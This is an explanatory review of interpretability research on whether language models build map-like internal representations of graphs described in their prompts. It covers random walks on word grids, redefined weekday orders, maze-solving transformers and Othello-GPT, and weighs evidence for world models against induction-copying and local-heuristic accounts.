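Using these as horizontal and vertical coordinates puts A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1), C at (−1, 0) and D at (0, −1), the corners of a square in the right order. This is a spectral embedding. Park and colleagues proved that if activations minimise energy without collapsing, the activations' first two principal components are exactly these coordinates. In Llama, the cosine similarity between the components and the predicted coordinates was about 0.95 for the grid, 0.94 for the ring and 0.75 for the hexagonal lattice.

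The hypothesis may also explain the sudden bend in accuracy. If the edges seen so far leave the graph in separate pieces, minimising energy can separate the pieces without arranging the nodes inside them. As edges accumulate, small pieces merge until one suddenly covers most of the graph, a transition that physicists study as percolation. The bend came later on larger grids, following a power law, but Park and colleagues call the analogy loose and say that a proper test would need graphs that differ in size by a factor of at least 100.

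Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer a different account, although Yang and Tanaka also worked on the original study. They argue that falling energy results from the process and is "not the fundamental cause". Their theory starts from the observation that more than 70% of attention connections in Llama-3.1-8B go to earlier copies of the current word, its neighbours in the graph, words in general, or the first token. Attending to neighbours averages a word's vector with theirs. Over many layers, this averaging removes features that differ sharply between neighbours, including most of the words' ordinary meanings, and keeps those that change gradually across the graph, such as how far left or right a word is.

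This explains why energy falls without reaching zero, since the gradual features survive. It also explains why the outer parts of the plotted grid look squeezed. A walk visits central words more often, so they count more in the averages. The theory predicts that occasional errors in the walk should do little harm, and when Yang and colleagues replaced 1% of steps with jumps to random words, the model's predictions eventually stopped including invalid moves. But the derivation takes the attention patterns as given and doesn't require the layout to help with prediction, so a grid could form this way even if the model never used it.

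### When the days of the week change places

With unrelated words, the layout has little to compete with. For a harder test, Park and colleagues used the days of the week, whose activations earlier research had found to lie on a circle in calendar order. They put the seven days on a new ring that linked days not normally next to each other, and filled the prompt with random pairs of neighbours from this ring. (Prompts that state a new order outright are a separate case.)

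At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the calendar circle, while the third and fourth showed the new ring. Energy measured against the new ring also fell in the third and fourth components. So the prompt had added a second arrangement without removing the first.

The predictions changed more thoroughly than the activations. At first the model predicted days that followed calendar order. It soon gave these less probability, and with enough examples it predicted neighbours on the new ring. The components that explained most of the variation in the activations were therefore not the ones that matched its answers. A plot of activations can be a poor guide to how a model represents its situation, because the most visible structure may be left over from training.

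### Moving a word on the map

Park and colleagues also ran a small set of interventions, which they describe as preliminary. They took the activation at the last word of the prompt, say "apple", and picked another word as a target, say "sand". They then changed the first two components of the activation to match the average for "sand", and left the rest alone. If the model uses these components to tell where it is, it should now predict a neighbour of "sand". The team repeated this in 1,000 prompts for every possible target. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the target:

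| Edit | Ring | Grid | Hexagonal lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two components | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| First three components | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Random vector | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| No edit | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The scores without an edit are above zero because different words can share neighbours. Against that baseline, changing two or three directions out of 4,096 has a large effect, and a random edit has no effect. The hexagonal results are harder to interpret because, after the two-component edit, the model gave 69% of its probability to the target's neighbours on average, yet its top three predictions included one of those neighbours in only 32% of cases.

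*Priors in Time* (2025) reports a similar edit on Gemma-2-2B, with walks of various lengths on a nine-word graph. The edit used only the part of each activation that was predictable from earlier tokens. It shifted the model's predictions in the way the graph implied for four of the nine target words.

Park and colleagues conclude that the components have a strong but incomplete causal role. They leave open how the layout forms and exactly how it relates to the predictions, and they warn that two-dimensional plots of such large vectors can mislead. Their edits show that the layout has some effect on graph tracing. But an edit that moves "apple" to where "sand" lies may just make the model treat the current word as "sand", and it could then copy whatever followed "sand" earlier in the walk. The Othello edits changed the model's representation of the board, and the model then predicted moves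 that were legal only on the new board. The equivalent test here would add or remove an edge in the activations and check whether the model's predictions changed to match. Park and colleagues did not try this.

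## Mazes, orders and family trees stated in the prompt

In graph tracing, the edges appear only as consecutive words in a walk. Many other prompts state the links outright, for example that one cell opens onto another, that James is Joseph's father, or that Wednesday comes before Monday. Researchers have added and removed single edges in small models trained on such prompts, which is the test that was missing for random walks.

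### Opening and closing passages in a maze

A maze is a graph whose nodes are cells and whose edges are the openings between neighbouring cells. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained small transformers on mazes written as text. Each prompt listed the openings in random order and then named a start and a target, and the model had to write out the path. A maze of four cells might read

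(0,0) ↔ (0,1) ; (1,1) ↔ (0,1) ; (1,0) ↔ (1,1) ; start (0,0), target (1,0),

and the right answer would be (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,0). Every cell was a single token, so nothing in the token for (0,1) indicated that it lies next to (0,0).

The team trained linear probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt, one probe for each side of each cell, to predict whether that side had a wall. In the best models the probes were more than 90% accurate, usually after the second layer, so a single vector encoded most of the maze's layout. For comparison, in a 6×6 maze with no loops and no closed-off cells, answering "wall" along the outer edge and "open" everywhere else would score about 65%. In a smaller model, trained only on mazes without forks, the team also found what they called an adjacency head, an attention head that attended mostly to cells one step away through an opening and little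 to neighbours behind a wall.

These results did not show that the models used the maze they encoded. Probe accuracy and maze-solving improved at about the same time during training, but a linear probe could not decode the maze from some models that solved mazes well. Models could also reach the target without following the passages. On 6×6 mazes with forks, the smaller model reached the target 94.5% of the time but produced a path that crossed no walls only 37.5% of the time. The larger model's paths crossed no walls 84% of the time.

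Early attempts to edit the maze along the probes' directions had little success. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, traced where the models assemble each link and edited it there. They trained two six-layer models, Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. The models differ mainly in how they encode token order. Stan learned a separate vector for each position in the prompt, while Terry uses a rotary encoding, which depends on how far apart two tokens are.

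Each entry in the list consists of a cell, an arrow, a cell and a semicolon, so the two linked cells are always one and three tokens before the semicolon. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's attend from the semicolon to those two positions and copy the cells there. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, one of Stan's three heads copies mainly from white cells and the other two mainly from black ones. Neighbouring cells always differ in colour, so together the heads collect both ends of every link.

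Spies and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find the directions that encode each link. This network expresses an activation as a sum of a few features chosen from many candidates. Terry had one feature for each link, while Stan also had a feature that all links shared. They suspect the earlier edits failed because a single direction from a probe would have disturbed the shared feature too.

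To add a link, they set its feature to the highest value they had observed. They did this at every semicolon, because a link that isn't in the list has no semicolon of its own. To remove a link, they set its feature to zero. An edit counted as successful if the model then behaved correctly in the altered maze. They ran 200 tests for each link. Adding links worked better than removing them in both models. In Stan, adding worked in 35% of cases and removing never did.

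Stan scored zero on the removal test because the prompts contained one link more than any maze in training, and Stan cannot solve mazes from prompts that long even without an edit. It could handle an extra link that the researchers added in the activations, so the obstacle is the length of the text, not the number of links. Terry handles long prompts better, but removing a link was still less effective than adding one. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on the presence of a link than on its absence. Later layers may also recover the removed link from its two cells, which are still in the prompt.

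*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) cites this work as showing that transformers construct causal world models of mazes. The added links support that description much more than the removals do. As in the Othello work, though, the models had trained only on this task.

### Edge lists and adjacency lists

The maze prompts are edge lists, which give one link at a time. An adjacency list instead names each node once and puts all its neighbours after it. For the ring A, B, C, D, with each link listed in both directions, the two formats are:

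Edge list: A B | A D | B A | B C | C B | C D | D A | D C

Adjacency list: A : B D , B : A C , C : B D , D : A C

The first takes 23 tokens and the second 19, and the gap widens as nodes gain neighbours. Both determine the same adjacency matrix. Dai, Yang and colleagues (*From Sequence to Structure*, 2025) proved that a sufficiently wide transformer can find a given shape, such as a triangle, from either format. They then trained small transformers from scratch to pick out triangles, squares and pentagons in graphs of four to eight nodes. Larger shapes needed more layers in both formats, and edge lists needed more layers than adjacency lists to reach similar accuracy.

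Dai and colleagues suggest that the extra length of edge lists may be the cause. Another possible reason is that an adjacency list already groups each node's neighbours, while an edge list may scatter them across the prompt. A model has to bring these neighbours together to find a triangle. In either case, a probe at a fixed layer could find less of a graph in an edge list just because the model has not yet collected it, so results from the two formats are hard to compare layer by layer.

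### "The cup is above the table"

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a general language model, a Llama with 3 billion parameters, links stated in short, ordinary sentences such as "The cup is above the table". The sentences covered 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. This result alone doesn't establish a learned world model, because the sentence states the relation, and a classifier that looked for the word "above" would do just as well.

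Tehenan and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce the relations to three dimensions, in which opposites such as "left" and "right" pointed in nearly opposite directions. In the same three dimensions, the sum of the directions for "above" and "right" lay within about 7 degrees of the direction for "diagonally above and right". The angle was 67 degrees in the full activation space, so the three-dimensional geometry describes a small part of what the model encodes about these phrases.

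They also tested whether the directions affect answers. They added one of them to the activation at the last token, just before the model answered, and asked where the object was. The model named the added direction in 74.3% of cases, but success varied greatly:

| Added direction | Model named it |
|---|---|
| Above | 100% |
| Below | 100% |
| Left | 100% |
| Right | 79% |
| In front | 62% |
| Behind | 5% |

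An edit so close to the output could work by making the word "above" more likely, without changing any object's position in a represented scene. Telling these explanations apart would require a question whose answer depends on the new position but doesn't contain "above", such as which of three objects is now highest.

### Distance for existence, direction for type

A set of sentences can describe a graph with several kinds of link. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) proposed that the distance between two items' representations in a model indicates whether the items are related, and the direction from one to the other indicates how. Earlier probes had found this kind of code for grammatical links between words.

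The probe is a matrix B that maps each item's activation into a smaller space. Let δᵢⱼ be the difference between the mapped positions of items i and j. The probe's estimate of the distance between them is the length of that difference,

dᵢⱼ = ‖δᵢⱼ‖.

For each type of relation r, such as "left of", the probe also learns a prototype direction pᵣ. The score for that relation is the cosine similarity

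cᵢⱼᵣ = (δᵢⱼ · pᵣ) / (‖δᵢⱼ‖ ‖pᵣ‖),

which is 1 if the difference points along the prototype, −1 if it points the opposite way, and 0 if the two are at right angles.

Suppose a prompt places a plane to the right of a ball and a shirt above the ball. An ideal probe could put the ball at (0, 0), the plane at (1, 0) and the shirt at (0, 1). Subtracting the ball's position from the plane's gives (1, 0), which scores 1 for "right of" and 0 for "above". The plane and the shirt are two steps apart in the graph but only about 1.41 apart in this space. This mismatch is acceptable because the probe is trained to rank the distances correctly, not to match their size.

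Diego-Simón and colleagues wrote descriptions in five domains:

| Domain | Example of a relation |
|---|---|
| Order of variables | x is greater than z |
| Spatial layouts | the ball is left of the plane |
| Social interactions | the pilot follows the teacher |
| Family trees | Amelia is the mother of James |
| Metro maps | the mall is one stop after the lake on line A |

Related items tend to appear close together in a text, so a probe might detect how near they are in the prompt rather than whether they are linked. To prevent this, the researchers shuffled the sentences and ended every prompt with a list of all the items in a fixed order, as in "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?" They took the activations from that list, trained the probe on 30 graphs per domain and tested it on 50 others.

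They scored the probe by rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. In the middle layers of Llama's 8-billion-parameter model, the correlation peaked at about 0.80 for existence and between 0.50 and 0.70 for type. Both correlations were near zero on an untrained copy of the network. The existence score compares all the distances in a graph, so 0.80 doesn't mean the probe found 80% of the links.

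Accuracy fell as the graphs grew. For social interactions and metro maps, adding just two items cut the type score by more than half. Rewording the relations lowered the scores a little. Giving the items new names lowered them much more, though they stayed well above the random baseline. The probe had therefore partly adapted to the 13 names it was trained on.

Metro maps had the lowest type scores, and their structure became readable only in later layers. Part of the difficulty comes from the code, since two stations can be close on a flat map but many stops apart along the lines. The code has a related problem with family trees. If "mother of" and "father of" are fixed directions, adding them in either order leads to the same point, yet a mother's father and a father's mother are different people. The code can hold at most for small parts of such graphs. Type scores for family trees were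 still fairly high even in early layers, probably because first names reveal gender.

Two tests examined whether the model relies on this code. In the first, Diego-Simón and colleagues asked the model about one relation in each of 500 graphs. The model favoured the right answer less in graphs where the probe made larger errors about types. They found no such correlation for errors about distances, which encode whether items are linked.

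In the other test, the researchers converted a prototype direction back into an activation vector and added or subtracted it at the token for the correct answer. Adding it in the middle layers made the correct answer more probable, and subtracting it made it less probable. This shows that the direction matters, but they compared only the two signs of one vector and didn't test a random vector of the same size. They also didn't replace one graph with another and check for the answer that the new graph implies, as the Othello edits did.

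### Redefining the week

In the experiments so far, the prompt did not contradict anything the model had learned in training. David and Fomin (2026) created such a conflict in *Context is King* by telling language models that they were working in a redefined calendar. They listed the seven days in a scrambled order, such as one beginning with Wednesday and Monday, and told the models that the normal order did not apply. They then asked questions such as "What is 1 step after Monday?"

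They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the layers, and averaged it over many questions about the same day to get one point per day. After subtracting the mean of all seven points, they ranked the distances between the points and correlated them with the number of steps between the days on a ring. For Gemma-31B, an open model from Google with 31 billion parameters, the correlation was +0.87 with the stated order and −0.03 with the normal one. Months and clock hours gave similar results. None of the 5,040 possible orderings of the days fitted better than the stated one.

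The model also uses the state at the last token to prepare its answer, so the ring might come more from the question than from the calendar. The ring weakened when the prompt only mentioned a day in passing, but the correlation with the stated order was still 0.52 higher than with the normal order.

A model might produce this result by relabelling a ring it had learned in training. To rule that out, David and Fomin told the model instead that the days formed a tree, with each day as the parent or child of others. The same seven days now lined up by their depth in the tree, and the ring disappeared. They also built rings and trees out of nouns with no natural order, such as "river", "chair" and "tiger". On a tree of 31 nouns in Gemma-31B, distances between the points had a 0.73 correlation with differences in depth.

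However, nouns at the same depth lay close together, while parent-child pairs were the farthest apart, so the layout is not a map of the tree in the usual sense. It would score worse than a random arrangement on normalised Dirichlet energy, which is low when linked nodes are close. A probe that relies on short distances between related items would also fail. A model can evidently encode a true property of a graph, here the level of each node, without placing neighbours close together. David and Fomin do not claim that the layout is faithful to the tree.

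### Swapping one day for another

David and Fomin patched activations to test whether the models use the stated order. For a question about what comes after Monday, for example, they replaced the activation at "Monday" with the one for "Friday" from the same prompt and checked whether the model answered with the day after Friday. They did this for all 42 ordered pairs of different days, under two scrambled orders.

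Gemma-31B gave the day after Friday in the stated order every time. When the prompt described the normal week, the same kind of swap produced Saturday every time. In each setting, the answer that fitted the other order came up at the chance rate of one in seven. A random vector of the same size had no effect beyond chance.

The answer therefore depends on which day the model takes the question to be about, and on the order that the prompt sets out. David and Fomin conclude that the model computes the successor and does not look it up in a fixed table. That is right for a table stored in the weights, which could not contain a scrambled week. But the prompt itself contains such a table. After the swap, a model that found "Friday" in the stated list and copied the next entry would give exactly the same answers. The edit changes the day in question and leaves the order alone, so it has the same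 gap as the edit that moved "apple" to the position of "sand" in the random-walk study. David and Fomin acknowledge that the swap doesn't identify the ring as the thing that carries the effect. (Whether models hold relations as geometry or retrieve them when needed is a question that experiments on tables address more directly.)

Results on multi-step questions also suggest that the ring has a limited role. Gemma-31B always answered correctly when asked for the next day in the scrambled week. Across questions about one to six steps ahead, its accuracy was 57% when it had to answer immediately and 100% when it worked through the order one day at a time. In the normal week, it could jump several days ahead with few errors. If the model could read positions off the new ring, three steps should not be so much harder than one.

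### Why examples gave a different result

In Park and colleagues' experiment, the normal week still dominated the activations after many examples of a new ring, and the new order appeared only in weaker components. David and Fomin point to two differences between the experiments that could explain this. Their own prompt gave a rule and cancelled the old order, whereas Park and colleagues used pairs of neighbouring days without stating that the calendar had changed. David and Fomin also measured activations at the last token before the answer, while Park and colleagues averaged them at the day names.

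Where the activations are measured explains at least part of the disagreement, because both results can occur in a single prompt. David and Fomin tracked Gemma-31B's activations from the name of the day to the end of the question, and found that they still showed the normal week at the day's name but showed the scrambled one by the end. This also fits Park and colleagues' experiment, where the model's predictions did follow the new ring. Neither study compared a stated rule with examples at the same token in the same model, so how much the rule adds is unknown.

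The choice of model may also matter. Park and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B. In David and Fomin's test, that model had a correlation of only 0.08 with the stated order, so even an explicit rule did not produce the new ring in it.

### Where smaller models fail

David and Fomin ran the weekday test on eight models. The table leaves out Llama-3.1-8B, which they did not patch. The last two columns give the share of swaps after which the model answered with the right successor, each at the layer where the swap worked best:

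| Model | Correlation with stated order | Correlation with normal order | Swap works, stated order | Swap works, normal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | 0.87 | −0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-12B | 0.81 | −0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-E4B | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-E2B | 0.60 | −0.06 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-27B | 0.67 | −0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-9B | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
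| Qwen-4B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

The smaller models fail in different ways. Qwen-9B largely keeps the normal order of the week, but it adopts a new order for the months much more readily (correlation 0.60). Qwen-4B and Llama-3.1-8B lose accuracy over several steps even in the normal week, so some of their errors come from counting rather than from the new order. The small Gemma models form a rough version of the new ring. David and Fomin conclude that forming a rough map is easy but using it accurately takes a larger model. They don't identify which attention heads or MLPs account for the difference.

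In the models below 12 billion parameters, the swap worked only in early layers. There, inserting the new day's activation one token away from the day's name could also change the answer, so the edit probably acts much like rewriting the word in the prompt. In the larger models, the swap still worked almost halfway through the network, and only when the activation was inserted at the name itself.

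The two kinds of measurement also disagree in the smaller models. Qwen-9B has almost no trace of the stated ring, yet it output the day that the stated order required after 89% of swaps, so a model can evidently follow a stated order without arranging the days to match.

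## The view that copying and local rules are enough

Defenders of the second view hold that a model can predict well by copying from the prompt or by applying many small rules, and that a map-like layout can appear as a side effect. If so, it is not surprising that Qwen-9B could follow a scrambled week that left little trace in its activations. The best evidence for this view comes from the word grid and Othello, the same two cases the first view relies on.

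### Recalling what came next

Arditi argues for graph tracing in the 2026 blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. An induction circuit repeats a word that followed the current one earlier in the random walk, which always gives a valid answer. After several visits to "apple", the circuit can retrieve several successors and divide the probability among them. A walk of 1,400 words on the 16-word grid visits each word almost 90 times on average, so each of its neighbours has many chances to follow it. The model can do all this without representing the grid as a whole.

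To test the idea on Llama-3.1-8B, Arditi set the outputs of selected attention heads to zero and measured accuracy over 16 walks. The selected heads were those that had behaved most like induction heads or previous-token heads on repeated random strings:

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
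| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Thirty-two heads are only 3% of the model's total, so the contrast with random heads is striking. Accuracy still rose as the walk went on when the top induction heads were removed, but it levelled off when the top previous-token heads were removed. A likely reason is that weaker induction heads can partly replace the strongest ones, but all induction heads depend on information from previous-token heads.

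Arditi then repeated the plots of the word grid with heads removed. The grid remained without the top 32 induction heads but disappeared without the top 32 previous-token heads. The second result fits either view, since the model lost both the grid and most of its accuracy. The first is more informative, because accuracy dropped by more than half even though the grid remained. The grid is therefore not enough for good predictions, but it could still contribute to them, for instance if the removed induction heads were among the components that use it. Ransome argues from further interventions that copying is not the whole explanation, as does *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026).

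According to the abstract of Arditi's post on the conference website, induction circuits can "fully" explain the model's performance, while the layout "could result from" previous-token heads. The claim about performance is slightly stronger than the ablations support, because with 32 induction heads removed, accuracy was still about twice the 19% expected from guessing randomly among the words. Weaker induction heads may account for the remaining above-chance accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show this.

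### How mixing neighbours draws a map

Why would previous-token heads produce a grid? In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour of the current one. A head that copies information from the previous word therefore adds something of a neighbour to each word's vector. Over many occurrences, every neighbour gets its turn, and the word's average vector comes to contain the word itself plus an average of its neighbours. Arditi models this as a single step,

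ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (1/|N(i)|) Σ eⱼ,

where eᵢ is the starting vector for node i, N(i) is the set of its neighbours, |N(i)| is their number, and the sum runs over those neighbours.

The ring A, B, C, D shows what this does. Give the four nodes vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, so that every pair is at a squared distance of 2 and nothing reveals the ring. After one step the vectors are

A = (1, ½, 0, ½), B = (½, 1, ½, 0), C = (0, ½, 1, ½), D = (½, 0, ½, 1).

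The squared distance between A and B, and between every other linked pair, is now 1. It is still 2 between A and C and between B and D. One round of averaging, with no prediction, has therefore arranged the four points as a unit square with its corners in the right order. The normalised Dirichlet energy has fallen from 4/6 to 4/8, the lowest value possible for any arrangement of this ring.

For a larger ring, it helps to break the vectors into waves. Number the nodes from 0 to n − 1. Wave pattern k assigns node i the value cos(2πki/n), which rises and falls k times around the ring. The average of the two neighbouring values is

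½ [cos(2πk(i − 1)/n) + cos(2πk(i + 1)/n)] = cos(2πk/n) · cos(2πki/n).

The neighbours' average is thus the same pattern multiplied by cos(2πk/n). Adding it to the node's own value multiplies the pattern by 1 + cos(2πk/n). The same holds for the matching sine wave. Random starting vectors with thousands of dimensions contain all the patterns in nearly equal amounts, so after the step the variance of each pattern is close to the square of its factor. For a ring of ten nodes:

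| Pattern k | Factor | Variance after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 3.27 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Pattern 5 switches sign from each node to the next, so the neighbours' average cancels it. Pattern 0 has the same value at every node and would grow the most, but principal component analysis removes it by subtracting the mean. The analysis then picks the directions with the most variance, which are the cosine and sine versions of pattern 1. Using them as coordinates puts node i at (cos(2πi/10), sin(2πi/10)), so the ten nodes form a circle in the right order. These two patterns hold about 60% of the variance after mixing, whereas any two patterns held about 22% before.

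On a grid, the smoothest patterns change gradually from left to right and from top to bottom, so the same process should spread the words out in rows and columns. Arditi checked this with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each. Plotted on their first two components, the vectors formed a shapeless cloud before the step and a clear four-by-four grid after it.

If mixing determines a word's position, single activations of the word should also vary with the word before it, whereas a stored map would put them in much the same place wherever the word occurs. Arditi plotted the last 200 activations of a walk separately and found that they varied with the previous word. The activation for "math" tended to lie between the average positions of "plane" and "math" when it followed "plane", and between those of "egg" and "math" when it followed "egg". This doesn't rule out a stored map to which the previous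 word adds a shift, but it is direct evidence of mixing.

The formula simplifies what an attention head does, as Arditi acknowledges. Before adding the previous word's vector, a head passes it through matrices that keep only a limited number of dimensions and can turn what remains in new directions. Suppose that on the ring A, B, C, D the copied information keeps its length but ends up at right angles to all the original vectors. A and C have the same neighbours, so they receive the same addition and stay at a squared distance of 2. A and B receive different additions, and their squared distance grows from 2 to 3. Neighbours would then be farther apart than opposite corners, so the map would be wrong. Mixing produces the right map only if the copied part keeps some of its original direction. The in-between positions of words like "math" suggest that it does in Llama, but one head alone cannot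 copy a vector in full. The model also has many heads, MLPs and layers that transform the result further.

### Why the grid takes so long to appear

Arditi points out that the explanation also doesn't account for why the grid becomes clear only after many words, when previous-token heads are active from the start of the walk. Part of the delay could arise because, early in the walk, a word has followed only one or two of its neighbours. But that can't explain why the grid keeps getting clearer. The plots by Park and colleagues used about three activations per word whether the walk had run for 200 tokens or 1,400. If each activation contained only the word and its predecessor, the later plots should have been no clearer than the earlier ones.

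The theory of Yang and colleagues, which Arditi suggests may be more complete, can explain the improvement. In their account, a word draws on earlier occurrences of its neighbours throughout the prompt, not just on the word before it. Early on, chance decides which neighbours have come up more often. As the walk goes on, these differences even out, and the activation for each word settles towards a fixed vector that depends only on the word. They proved that, under their assumptions, the remaining distance at position k is very likely to be no more than

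γ/√k,

where γ does not depend on k. Going from position 100 to position 400 halves this limit, and going on to position 1,600 halves it again. Slow settling of this kind fits a grid that sharpens over hundreds of words. Since the formula gives only an upper limit, it doesn't predict when the grid should become visible.

The second part of the theory concerns depth. At every layer, attention turns a word's vector into a weighted sum of the vector itself, the average of its neighbours, the average of all words, and the first token. The last two are the same for every word, so they shift the whole arrangement without changing its shape. On a ring, if the word itself has weight a and its neighbours have weight b, each layer multiplies pattern k by

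a + b cos(2πk/n).

Arditi's single step is the case in which both weights are 1. On the ring of ten, repeating that step three times raises the share of variance in the first two components from about 60% to 87%. So depth makes a layout clearer, which helps explain why the graph shows up best in late layers. Yang and colleagues also allow an MLP after each attention step, as long as it doesn't amplify the rough patterns too much relative to the smooth ones. As the prompt and then the number of layers grow without limit, the rough part becomes negligible compared with the smooth one. Residual connections, which keep an unchanged copy of each vector, slow this process but don't necessarily stop it.

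Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B agree with the theory. Yang and colleagues adjusted for the overall size of the activations and found that total energy fell from layer to layer while energy in the smoothest patterns rose. This is hard to explain if the model simply minimises energy, as Park and colleagues proposed, because the smooth patterns should then shrink too.

The theory and the ablations point to different heads as the ones that do the mixing. The proof by Yang and colleagues assumes that a head divides its attention among a word's neighbours roughly in proportion to how often each has occurred. A previous-token head doesn't fit this assumption, because it puts nearly all its weight on one neighbour. An induction head, which looks back at what followed earlier copies of the word, comes closer. Yet in Arditi's experiment the grid survived the removal of induction heads but not of previous-token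 heads. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that later heads find the neighbours using information from previous-token heads. Removing the previous-token heads would then stop both their own mixing and that of the later heads, while removing 32 induction heads would leave many weaker ones in place.

### Copying beyond the grid

Arditi limits the explanation to the four-by-four grid, where copying a successor is always enough, and suggests studying tasks with hierarchical or context-dependent structure next. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations on one such task with synthetic token sequences. With all induction heads removed, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance level. A model with 3 billion parameters still did better than chance, but much worse than it had with them intact.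 Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

Kapl and colleagues found a similar dependence on induction heads in models of ordinary text. Removing the heads that behaved most like induction heads made the models worse at learning tasks from a few examples and at predicting tokens late in a passage. Another type of head, which carries information about the task the examples demonstrate, also mattered. These experiments show that induction heads are necessary, but not that they are enough. A model may need them to copy an earlier pattern and need something else to decide which pattern applies, and removing them would harm its predictions in that case too.

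Prompts that omit some transitions would test copying more directly. Suppose a walk passes from "apple" to "bird" several times but never from "bird" to "apple". Because the edge runs both ways, a model that used a map of the graph could predict "apple" after "bird", but an induction circuit that recalls only the words that came right after "bird" earlier in the prompt could not.

### Othello as a collection of small rules

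Simple copying won't work in Othello, because players can use each square only once, so repeating an earlier move is always illegal. The corresponding claim for Othello-GPT is that it uses a large number of local rules to work out the board and the legal moves. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues make this claim in an interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024).

One of their rules concerns four squares in a row, A4 to D4. If a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning the colour of the player who just moved. This is a reasonable guess, since the new disc at A4 may have trapped the discs beside it. But the rule also applies when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and the model then needs more layers to reach the right answer. When Lin and colleagues read the board layer by layer, the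 probability that a square was "theirs" often rose and fell before it settled, as one would expect if the model were adding up many unreliable clues.

Lin and colleagues searched the second half of the network for neurons (single units in an MLP) that detect the lines of discs that make a move legal. The board has 1,036 such patterns. They found 610 neurons that were each active almost exactly when any pattern from a small group was present, where all the patterns in the group made the same move legal. Neurons of this kind in layers 4 to 6 covered 75% of all patterns. Other neurons seemed to track the move number, which is a useful clue because edges and corners rarely become available early in the game.

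However, removing pattern neurons had little effect. In layers 3 to 6, it lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5%. In the last layer, it raised the probability by 15%, so the neurons there suppress those moves. Lin and colleagues suspect that this suppression helps the model give all legal moves equal probability, as training on random games requires.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues searched for such neurons systematically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activity. The questions were about the contents of each square, the latest move and the discs it had flipped. At layer 5, trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The model still predicted legal moves accurately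 when the team replaced well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed those neurons, most of all in layers 5 and 6.

They also tested whether neurons serve the particular patterns that their trees describe. For each square they chose two lines that could make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They removed the neurons for one line and compared positions where the move was legal because of that line with positions where it was legal because of the other:

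| Effect on the move | All squares, targeted line | All squares, other line | Outer 48 squares, targeted line | Outer 48 squares, other line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons are therefore fairly specific to their lines. The results for all squares are more reliable than those for the outer squares alone, because Singh and colleagues excluded the 12 central squares after finding weaker effects there. Even on the outer squares, about two thirds of the targeted moves kept more than a tenth of their probability. They conclude that the model must have other ways of predicting these moves. Short trees also miss rules with many conditions and computations spread over several neurons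 or attention heads.

### Rules that use a board and rules that replace it

These decision trees test the state of the board rather than the list of moves, so a neuron that follows one is following a rule about what is on which square. The trees worked about as well when Singh and colleagues gave them the board as read from the model's activations. They conclude that the rules operate on an internal model of the board. The rule-based neurons in the later layers are therefore evidence for the first view as much as for the second.

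A comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that local rules may be the only practical way for a transformer's earlier layers to compute the board. To work out which discs a move flips, the model needs their colours before the move, and those depend on all the earlier flips. The model has computed the board at earlier moves, but each of those boards is complete only around layer 5. Attention at the current move can't read them until the next layer, by which time the current board should also be complete. The model therefore has to use partial information, such as estimates that are usually right. A general rule for trapping discs would not obviously save computation either, because the model would still have to apply it at every square in every direction.

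If this is right, Othello-GPT uses the heuristics to compute its board, and the two views are compatible. Lin and colleagues leave room for this. They could not rule out that the model also learned a compact algorithm, and they planned to rebuild Othello-GPT by hand from the rules they find, to support the idea that it computes a board as a step in making its predictions.

A stronger version of the second view, that the rules produce predictions directly from the list of moves without representing the board, does conflict with the first. The edits to Othello-GPT are strong evidence against this version. The list of moves stayed the same, so rules that used only the list would have kept producing the same predictions, but the predictions changed to fit the edited board. Direct rules could still supplement the board representation late in the game, when the legal moves often become readable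 before the full position does.

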